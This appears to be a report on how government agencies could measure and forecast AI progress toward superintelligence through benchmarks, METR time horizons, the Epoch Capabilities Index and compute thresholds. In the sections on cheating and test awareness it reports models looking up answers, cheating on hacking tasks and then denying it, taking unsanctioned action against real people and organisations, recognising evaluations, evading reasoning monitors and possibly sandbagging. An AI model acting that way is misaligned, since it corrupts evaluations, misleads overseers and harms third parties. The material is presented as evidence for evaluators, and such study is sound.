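The scale that CAISSI uses for hacking ability shows why a saturated test is so uninformative. The centre combines results from several benchmarks, and an extra 400 points on its scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. In the simplest version of such a scale, tasks have a difficulty in the same units, and the odds of success are

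10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. With 400 points more, the odds are 10 to 1, a 91% chance, and with 800 points more they are 100 to 1, a 99% chance. Suppose a benchmark has 41 equally difficult tasks, and one model is 800 points above them and another 1,200. The stronger model has ten times better odds on every task, but it will solve 40.96 tasks on average and the weaker one 40.59, so a few runs would not be enough to reliably distinguish them.

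AISI's shorter hacking tasks, the longest of which would take an expert 12 hours, are already too easy for some models. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, even with a cap on the tokens it could use. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. The cap keeps the test usable, but it also changes what the test measures, because a model can now improve its score by using fewer tokens.

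### Leaked answers and cheating

A model can look more capable than it is if a benchmark's questions and answers end up in its training data, because it may reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out. Sarma and colleagues report evidence of this problem, called contamination, across widely used tests. An agency can reduce the problem by writing its own questions and keeping them secret, as AISI does for much of its work.

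Agents can also find the answers during a test. CAISI built a tool that searches the records of its past evaluations for cheating, and found several cases in coding and hacking benchmarks. In Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, some agents found published solutions online and submitted the answers. According to NIST, the only models that succeeded this way were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and the newer GPT-5 did so more often. This is a problem for an agency because more capable models may be better at inflating their own scores.

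AISI later tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Cutting off the internet prevents such lookups but makes the test less realistic, because real attackers have internet access. Leaving it on has caused more serious problems than a spoiled score. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times in the summer of 2026 with open internet access. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. An agency testing for something close to superintelligence would face the same choice with a more capable agent.

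### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness makes the results of some tests hard to interpret. If a model behaves well because it has recognised an evaluation, the agency learns little about how it behaves in use. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its tests on models from 2025 or earlier and found a few cases in which models recognised the evaluation and acted differently.

More recent evidence comes from system cards, which developers publish about their tests of a new model. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning (Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, 2026). These findings are worse together because testers often rely on a model's written reasoning to find out whether it has recognised a test.

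Evaluation awareness is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour, such as honesty, than for tests of ability, where a model that recognises the test usually has no reason to do worse. A model could still underperform on purpose, though AISI had found no unprompted case of this by late 2025. If such cases appeared, an agency could no longer assume that a low score came from weak elicitation or a real lack of ability. Strong results would keep most of their value as evidence, because a model cannot fake a working attack or a correct proof.

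### Where tests written by people run out

Most tests are a poor guide to how close a system is to superintelligence, which means abilities beyond the best humans, because humans write the questions and decide which answers are right. AISI's biology test has more than 280 open-ended questions. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38%, and by 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher (about 61%). An agency can conclude that these models answer such questions better than a typical specialist, but not that they are better than the best biologists in the world, who did not take the test.

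As models improve, marking mistakes matter more. Suppose the experts who wrote a 100-question test got five answers wrong. A flawless system would score 95, and a system that shared the experts' mistakes would score 100. The agency could have other experts review every disputed answer, but at some point they would have to judge reasoning that they could not have produced and might not follow. AISI uses an AI model to mark some of its questions, but that model might also be unable to follow the reasoning.

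Task length has a similar limit. Evaluators measure it by how long an expert takes to do the task, so they cannot assign a length to a task that no expert can do.

Test-makers also work more slowly than developers. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, with their hacking safeguards disabled, solved the range in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the totals as 12 out of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

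The two Astra models cannot be distinguished by success rate, but the newer one was faster and cheaper. It took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per solution, against 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor. An agency can therefore still learn from a saturated test by measuring speed and cost. Speed is also relevant to how close a system is to superintelligence, since Bostrom counted it as one route there.

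### Measuring beyond the best humans

Some tasks are much easier to check than to do, and an agency can use them to test abilities that its own staff lack. Zero Energy is partly such a test. AISI planted no route into the network, so the network's builders had no model answer, but they could still see whether an agent had taken over the target. AISI said that the Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. However, a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, and nobody was defending the network, as Thesis9 notes. The builders' own abilities also limited how difficult they could make the range.

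An agency could also test forecasting by asking an AI system and the best human forecasters for the probabilities of several hundred events over the next few months. Nobody can leak the answers, because they do not exist yet. One standard score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, so a forecaster who gave 80% to an event that happened scores 0.04, while one who gave 60% scores 0.16. The method is slow, though, and luck affects the results unless there are a lot of questions. Some events are also unpredictable for anyone, so even a vastly better thinker might score only slightly better.

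Contests can compare models at any level of ability. Chess programs have long been too strong for any human, and programmers still measure their progress by playing them against each other. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges, which could eventually lead to contests between attacking and defending models. But contests only measure models relative to each other, as do many of the comparisons that agencies already publish. CAISI, for example, found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026.

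Mathematics provides the strongest evidence so far that AI can exceed the best humans at something intellectually difficult. When a mathematician or an AI system writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a computer program can check every step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but this is usually far less work than checking the whole proof. If the problem was unsolved, contamination can't explain the result, because there was no answer to memorise.

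AI solved several famous open problems in late 2026. In November it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. An internal Anthropic model found a counterexample, so the answer is no, and a formal version of the proof passed computer checkers, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026). Six papers followed two days later, in which an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional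 sphere continuously but not smoothly. The main result has a Lean proof, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

On these problems, AI succeeded where the best mathematicians had failed for decades. A regulator could reasonably conclude that at least one AI system outperforms the best humans in at least one demanding field.

The results are much weaker evidence about intellectual work in general. Published successes do not show how many problems the models failed to solve. A system that solves 3 famous problems out of 5 is very different from one that solves 3 out of 500, but the published successes could look the same. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because software can check an attempt automatically. Developers can train a model on huge numbers of marked attempts, and a model can discard its failures until something works.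 Software cannot check a plan for reforming a school system this way, because the results take years to appear and people will disagree about whether they are good.

However, the proofs reflect more than a narrow skill like chess. GPT-6.2 Astra is a general-purpose model, and its experiments in Zero Energy were also original research, in a field with little resemblance to topology. This is some evidence that AI's research ability extends across fields where success is easy to check. Neither the proofs nor the hacking results show whether it extends to fields where success is hard to check, which is probably the more important question for superintelligence.

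An agency could learn more from open problems if it chose them in advance. It might publish a list of 100, have mathematicians rate their difficulty, and require developers to report every serious attempt and its cost. These reports would supply the missing failure rate and cover internal models, which produced both of the December results. An agency that tested only released models would have learned of these abilities only when the results became public.

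### Did the tests give warning?

AISI's hacking evaluations have the clearest public record because the institute has tested the same skill repeatedly and published some of its expectations. In this table, a warning is a public statement that would have led a reasonable official to expect the event at about that time.

| Event in 2026 | Was there a public warning? |
|---|---|
| April: Claude Mythos Preview is the first model to complete The Last Ones | Partly. In December, AISI reported rapid progress but said that models still struggled with realistic attacks in many stages |
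| Spring: Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceed AISI's trend for hacking tasks | No. They also exceeded a faster trend that AISI had estimated internally in February |
| July: Kimi K3 completes The Last Ones | Yes, though it came slightly early. In December, AISI had put models with public weights four to eight months behind the leaders |
| November: GPT-6.2 Astra solves Zero Energy in every run | No. AISI had expected the range to last much longer |

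The tests were best at predicting when an ability would spread. Once a leading closed model had completed The Last Ones, officials could reasonably expect an open-weight model to do so within months, and Kimi K3 did about three months later. The gap may be shrinking, which would give officials less warning. AISI found that open-weight models lagged by 6 to 10 months in hacking ability from January to September 2025, and it has since measured a shorter lag.

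They were worse at predicting jumps at the frontier. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. Its February estimate was 4.7 months. AISI described that estimate in a May post, after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had overtaken it. Officials who saw the internal figure in February had some warning that the public lacked.

Partial scores help a little. A model that reaches step 17 of 32 is more worrying than one that stops at step 5, and an agency can see this difference before any model completes the attack. But the steps are not equally difficult, so an agency cannot tell from the average score how soon a model will complete all 32.

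Zero Energy shows how late even a well-run test can be. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before the model's release, according to Constantin. OpenAI published the system card on 17 November, and AISI published its results on 1 December. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) then used the result to urge organisations to reassess their defences. The result was a useful warning to companies that had to defend themselves against future attacks, but it only confirmed that a model with this capability already existed. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, could already solve the range. AISI had written in October, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a model.

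The direction of the errors may matter more than their size. According to Thesis9, AISI has repeatedly had to raise its hacking forecasts in 2026. An unbiased forecaster would be too high about as often as too low, so an agency that keeps underestimating progress probably has a bias in its methods. Low token limits and limited elicitation are plausible causes. The agency could correct for the bias by raising its next forecast, but only if it keeps a record of earlier ones. AISI's record is short and covers only hacking, so the bias could be smaller or even reversed in other fields. A government that took AISI's published hacking estimates at face value would have been more likely to miss a jump in capability than to raise a false alarm.

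## Trend lines fitted to test results

AISI estimated how fast hacking ability was doubling by fitting a line to past test results. Researchers fit similar lines to broader measures of ability and extend them years into the future. The two best-known measures are the time horizon, from the research non-profit METR, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. An agency trying to forecast the date of superintelligence will probably start with one of them.

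### How METR computes a time horizon

METR measures an AI system's ability by the length of the tasks it can do, where length is the time a skilled person takes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) started with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as picking out a certain type of file from a list, took people a few seconds. One of the longer tasks, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, took eight hours.

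The researchers timed professionals, who had about five years' experience, on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, except for 21 tasks whose lengths the researchers had to estimate. Each AI agent then attempted every task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure.

The last step fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the agent's horizon, then

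P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50% whatever β is, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. On a chart of success against the logarithm of task length, the curve is a falling S, and the horizon is the point where it crosses 50%.

In the 2025 data, horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than horizons at 50% success. If the factor is five, β is about 0.86, and a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success would succeed on 80% of 3-hour tasks, 64% of 8-hour tasks and 36% of 32-hour tasks.

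The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A 50% success rate can include tasks that an agent always completes and others that it always fails. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

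### The doubling time and its revisions

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, which assumes a constant doubling time. Horizons rose from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for its o3 model in April 2025. The fitted doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. But o3 was well above the line, which suggested that progress had sped up.

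Later estimates gave shorter doubling times. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A statistical reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months, close to METR's own revised figure. METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a horizon of about one working week for GPT-6 Astra.

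The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. If METR's tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon is too long by a similar factor, and the slope of the line hardly changes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR hired better people for its harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

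The error bars on these estimates have become wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a law had set a threshold at 24 hours, an agency could not have said which side of it this model was on.

### The shortage of long tasks

The error bars are wide mainly because METR has too few long tasks. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In March, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) noted that none took more than 30 hours. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

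Making longer tasks is expensive. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so thirty month-long tasks would need about 20,000 hours of skilled work, roughly eight times as much as all the human timings in the original paper. According to a reply under the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, most work lasting over 16 hours isn't fully self-contained, so longer tests also tend to be less realistic. Timing people on a year-long task would take at least a year, and if the horizon doubles every four months, it would be eight times longer by then.

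METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. According to its full title, these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure".

### How much a forecast depends on the rate

Suppose a model has a 16-hour horizon, and an agency wants to know when one will reach 167 hours, a working month. That is a factor of 10.4, or about 3.4 doublings. It would take about 14 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and about 24 if it doubles every seven. The starting point matters as well, since METR's confidence intervals often span a factor of two in each direction:

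| Horizon today | Doublings to 167 hours | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 4.4 | 18 months | 31 months |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| 32 hours | 2.4 | 10 months | 17 months |

So the answer ranges from 10 to 31 months, and both rates in the table come from real data. The gap widens for longer horizons. Going from 16 hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes seven doublings, or 28 months at the faster rate and 49 at the slower one. Requiring 80% reliability, at which the horizon is five times shorter, adds another 9 or 16 months.

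These projections assume a constant doubling time. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, whose doubling time shrinks. But according to the reanalysis that found a doubling time of 4.3 months, the data can't distinguish between trajectories. Curves that nearly coincide over the past few years can reach a task length of one working year at dates many years apart.

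### Test tasks and real work

The same proportional increase in time horizon may not always reflect the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They see no reason to assume that the relationship between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for AI will stay the same beyond 30 hours. It could flatten again, so that horizons rise sharply with little change in ability, or steepen, so that steady progress looks like a stall.

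METR found similar exponential trends outside software, but time horizons differed greatly between fields. In video understanding, the time a task takes people was a poor predictor of whether AI would succeed at it. METR's November tests also included work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

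The sharpest criticism is that horizons on real work are far shorter than those on METR's chart. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of the chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

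If that ratio stayed constant at 33, the trend would hold but the forecasts would be delayed by about five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month rate. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations imply. If this continues, the chart overstates how fast AI is improving at real work, as well as how capable it already is. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence for that, and staff may have started giving the agents harder tasks, but this is still the comparison an agency should most want to see repeated.

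### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because benchmarks saturate, no single one can track progress for long. The ECI combines many benchmarks into one scale, using models that have been tested on more than one of them. If models A and B have scores on an old test, and B and C have scores on a newer, harder one, B's two scores make it possible to compare A with C.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a formula like the one for CAISI's hacking scale, but with a separate slope for each benchmark:

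expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α sets how sharply scores rise with capability near that difficulty. Software fits all three to the whole set of scores. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best ECI score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. An ECI value is abstract on its own, as Epoch AI acknowledges, but the trend can be converted into test score gains, which vary by benchmark. If a model scores 50% on both WeirdML and ARC-AGI, 14 more ECI points would raise its expected score to about 75% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and to about 95% on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

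*The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 ECI points for Claude Fable 5.2, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169. Five points is about four months of progress at the earlier rate. But Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, had given GPT-6 Astra 166. The scores probably differ because Epoch AI refits the index as new results arrive, which can shift the scores of models that have not changed. If a law set a threshold at, say, 170 ECI points, a refit could change a model's classification after its release.

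A single score also hides differences between subjects. In Lee's analysis, GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics with 170 but scored 164 in software, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of its employees.

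### Can anyone foresee a jump?

For a few years, the main argument about jumps in test scores concerned "emergent" abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defined these as abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could predict them by extending the smaller models' results. In multi-digit arithmetic, for example, scores stayed close to zero until models reached a certain size, then rose steeply.

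Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. If an answer needs ten correct steps and a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^10. As *p* rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, that probability rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. An all-or-nothing score therefore stays near zero and then rises sharply, while partial credit shows steady improvement. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers with partial credit, much of the apparent jump disappeared.

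This helps forecasters predict some jumps in the all-or-nothing score. Those jumps matter because an attacker needs the complete attack. But to predict one, an agency has to know the steps in advance and measure them separately, which it can't do for an ability nobody has thought of.

Later work supports a middle position, that averages are fairly predictable and particular abilities much less so. David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) extrapolated results to models trained with ten times as much computing power. The average error was 6 percentage points for a whole group of tasks and 18 for individual tasks. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), by Govind Pimpale and colleagues, applied similar methods to agents and predicted that the best would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified by the start of 2026. Anthropic had reported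 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 by then, so the forecast was somewhat high but still useful.

Detecting an acceleration that has already begun is a more modest aim, but still difficult. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes a method for detecting accelerations, which so far assumes one sharp break in the trend. Suppose progress on the ECI doubled overnight from 14 points a year to 28. After three months the best model would be only 3.5 points above the old trend line, and GPT-6 Astra's score differed by almost that much between two Epoch AI publications. An agency would probably need at least six months of results to be confident, and by then AI would have made a year's worth of progress at the old pace.

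### How published extrapolations have done

Some published forecasts can now be partly checked. Starting from o3's horizon of 110 minutes, a seven-month doubling time implied a horizon of about 11 hours by October 2026. A four-month doubling time implied about 41 hours, which is close to the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra. The comparison is imperfect because METR has changed its tasks since it measured o3. Kwa and colleagues had expected the horizon to reach one month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from a working week in autumn 2026, it would reach one month around the end of 2027 even with a seven-month doubling time.

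Cotra, who now works at METR, allowed for some acceleration, but her forecast was still too cautious. In January 2026, she gave a median forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours in February.

Other forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Greenblatt had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling and thought such progress might lead to an 8-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5's horizon was just over two hours.

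In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence soon follows. In its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the group estimates that events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues' trend, March 2025 | About 11 hours by October 2026 | About a working week | Too slow |
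| Pimpale and colleagues, 2025 | 87% on SWE-bench Verified by early 2026 | About 81% | Slightly too fast |
| Fast scenario that Greenblatt described | 8 hours by August 2025 | A little over 2 hours | Too fast |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | A detailed sequence of events | 70–90% of the expected pace | Somewhat too fast |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About a working week by November | Too slow |

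Forecasters who extended the long-run rate mostly predicted too little progress, and those who expected a sharp acceleration predicted too much. Five forecasts are too few to establish a rule, especially since three concern the same chart, but they suggest that not all forecasters share AISI's tendency to underestimate progress.

The AI Futures Project's grade also depends on which predictions it counts and how it combines them. It removed some old predictions and lists clear misses, such as its prediction that the Chinese government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026. News reports are also an unreliable source for its record, since several articles about its revisions contain substantial errors, according to the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

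It is too early to check the project's forecasts of the most important events. The next major milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. If progress runs at 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. One of the project's forecasters gives it a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. These forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so nobody will be able to score them cleanly if a government slows it down.

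The project used to estimate the date of this milestone by extending the trend in time horizons. It now gives more weight to "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In the simple version of its model, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The top of the range for uplift in a METR study was 1.2, though METR thinks the study was biased downward. Starting from 1.2, the same calculation gives 33 months. Uplift has a clearer end point than time horizons, but its starting point is largely a matter of judgement.

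### Why neither scale has a mark for superintelligence

The project moved away from time horizons partly because it could not say what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. Superintelligence is even harder to place on this scale, because tasks that no human can do have no length on it. A horizon of 10,000 hours would show that a model can do very long jobs of the kind METR tests, but it might do them no better than a competent professional.

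The ECI's two fixed points are AI models, so a score of 200 would show how far a model is above GPT-5 but not how it compares with the best humans. Epoch AI also includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%, so a system that scored above 90% on every existing test would have no ECI value until someone wrote harder ones. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the spacing of the points comes from modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ, so the ECI lacks the equal intervals that a measure of distance needs.

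An agency can use a trend line to make predictions and then check them. Before each major release, it could publish a range that it thinks has an 80% chance of containing the model's horizon or ECI score. If its ranges are right, about one model in ten should score above them. Three in a row would be a good reason to stop trusting the line. That would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if the errors were independent, and more often in practice because the models take many of the same tests.

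The trend line also helps governments plan. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments choose concrete events that would make them reassess their assumptions, such as an AI system completing a several-week software project unaided. On METR's tasks, GPT-6 Astra needs about one more doubling to reach a two-week horizon. A government that needs a year to prepare for that event should already have started, whether the doubling takes four months or seven.

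## Computing power as a proxy for capability

An agency can test a model only once it exists, and trend lines depend on the same tests. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, is available earlier because a developer has to reserve the chips before training starts. The European Union and California both use it to decide which models need extra attention, and Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, S. 2938, would do the same.

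*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists further advantages of measuring compute for a regulator. Compute is expensive, so a high threshold exempts small companies. A cloud provider can confirm how much compute a customer bought without seeing the customer's code or data. Companies also can't easily evade a threshold by training with less compute, because they usually end up with a weaker model.

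The notice may be short, though. Most compute has traditionally gone into pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, estimates that a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run that a model will cross a threshold.

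### Counting the operations

The usual estimate for a language model is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *C* is training compute, *N* is the number of parameters (roughly, the weights) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

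Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, was about this size. For models that activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token, *N* is the number of active parameters.

A regulator can check an estimate of training compute against the hardware used. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. If chips average 40% of full speed, 20,000 of them would need about 24 weeks to train the example model. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates, since a false figure for one would probably not match the other. Small errors hardly matter because the legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart.

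### What the thresholds trigger

| Rule | Threshold | Status | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Took effect in January 2026 | Publish a transparency report at release and report critical safety incidents; the largest developers also publish a safety framework |
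| S. 2938 | 10^26 | Bill | Give the Energy Department whatever it requests for testing, including the weights |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Revoked | Notify the government of training runs and share safety test results |

The example model is above the EU's threshold and below the other three. Under S. 2938, a developer that released a covered model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition of a covered model, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution.

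In the EU, crossing 10^25 only creates a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities". A provider can contest it with evidence about what the model can do, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, under the Act's Annex XIII. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the criteria:

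- the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the training compute, which the Commission may also gauge from cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output
- benchmark results and other evaluations, including autonomy, the ability to learn new tasks, and access to tools
- reach, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
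- the number of registered end users

Some of these criteria are more relevant to assessing superintelligence than compute is. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the definition identifies the leading models, however far they are from superintelligence. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's power to enforce these rules took effect on schedule in August.

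### What scaling laws predict

The case for compute rests on scaling laws, which are equations that relate a model's average prediction error to its size and training data. Researchers call this error the loss. It is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted one of the best-known scaling laws in 2022:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

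The first term is the error that remains however large the model gets, because nobody can fully predict text. The other two shrink as developers add parameters and data. For the example model, the formula gives a loss of about 1.82, which means a typical (geometric mean) probability of 16.2% for the correct token. Ten times as much compute, split evenly between parameters and data, lowers the loss to 1.78 and raises that probability to 16.8%, still below the ceiling of about 18.5% set by the first term.

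Scaling laws of this kind have held over several orders of magnitude, and a developer can use small training runs to predict the loss of a large one. But nobody can tell from a 0.04 change in loss whether the new model will be able to plan a research project. According to Erben and colleagues, compute correlates weakly with performance averaged over many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on individual ones. Similarly, in Owen's extrapolations, the errors for single tasks were three times those for the group. No loss value in the formula corresponds to superintelligence either, and a model could probably approach the formula's limit by learning more and more trivia about its training text.

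### Getting the same ability from less compute

Developers keep finding better algorithms and better data, so the compute needed for a given ability falls. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared 231 models and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every 8 months (95% interval: 5 to 14 months), which is close to a threefold gain each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, also counts the training that follows pre-training and gives a much higher best guess of a tenfold gain each year (80% interval: 2 to 50 times).

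The table applies these rates to the example model, which starts at 3.6 × 10^25.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute for the same ability two years later | Time until it falls below the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 9 × 10^24 | 22 months |
| 3 times | 4 × 10^24 | 14 months |
| 10 times | 3.6 × 10^23 | 7 months |
| 50 times | 1.4 × 10^22 | 4 months |

Even at the slowest rate, the computing power needed to match the example model's ability falls below the threshold in under two years. Some estimates of the rate are higher still. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds the smallest training run that has reached each level of ability and measures how quickly that minimum falls. The 60× figure depends on subjective weights for the different levels, and Epoch AI warns that fitting lines to so few models can produce absurdly fast rates.

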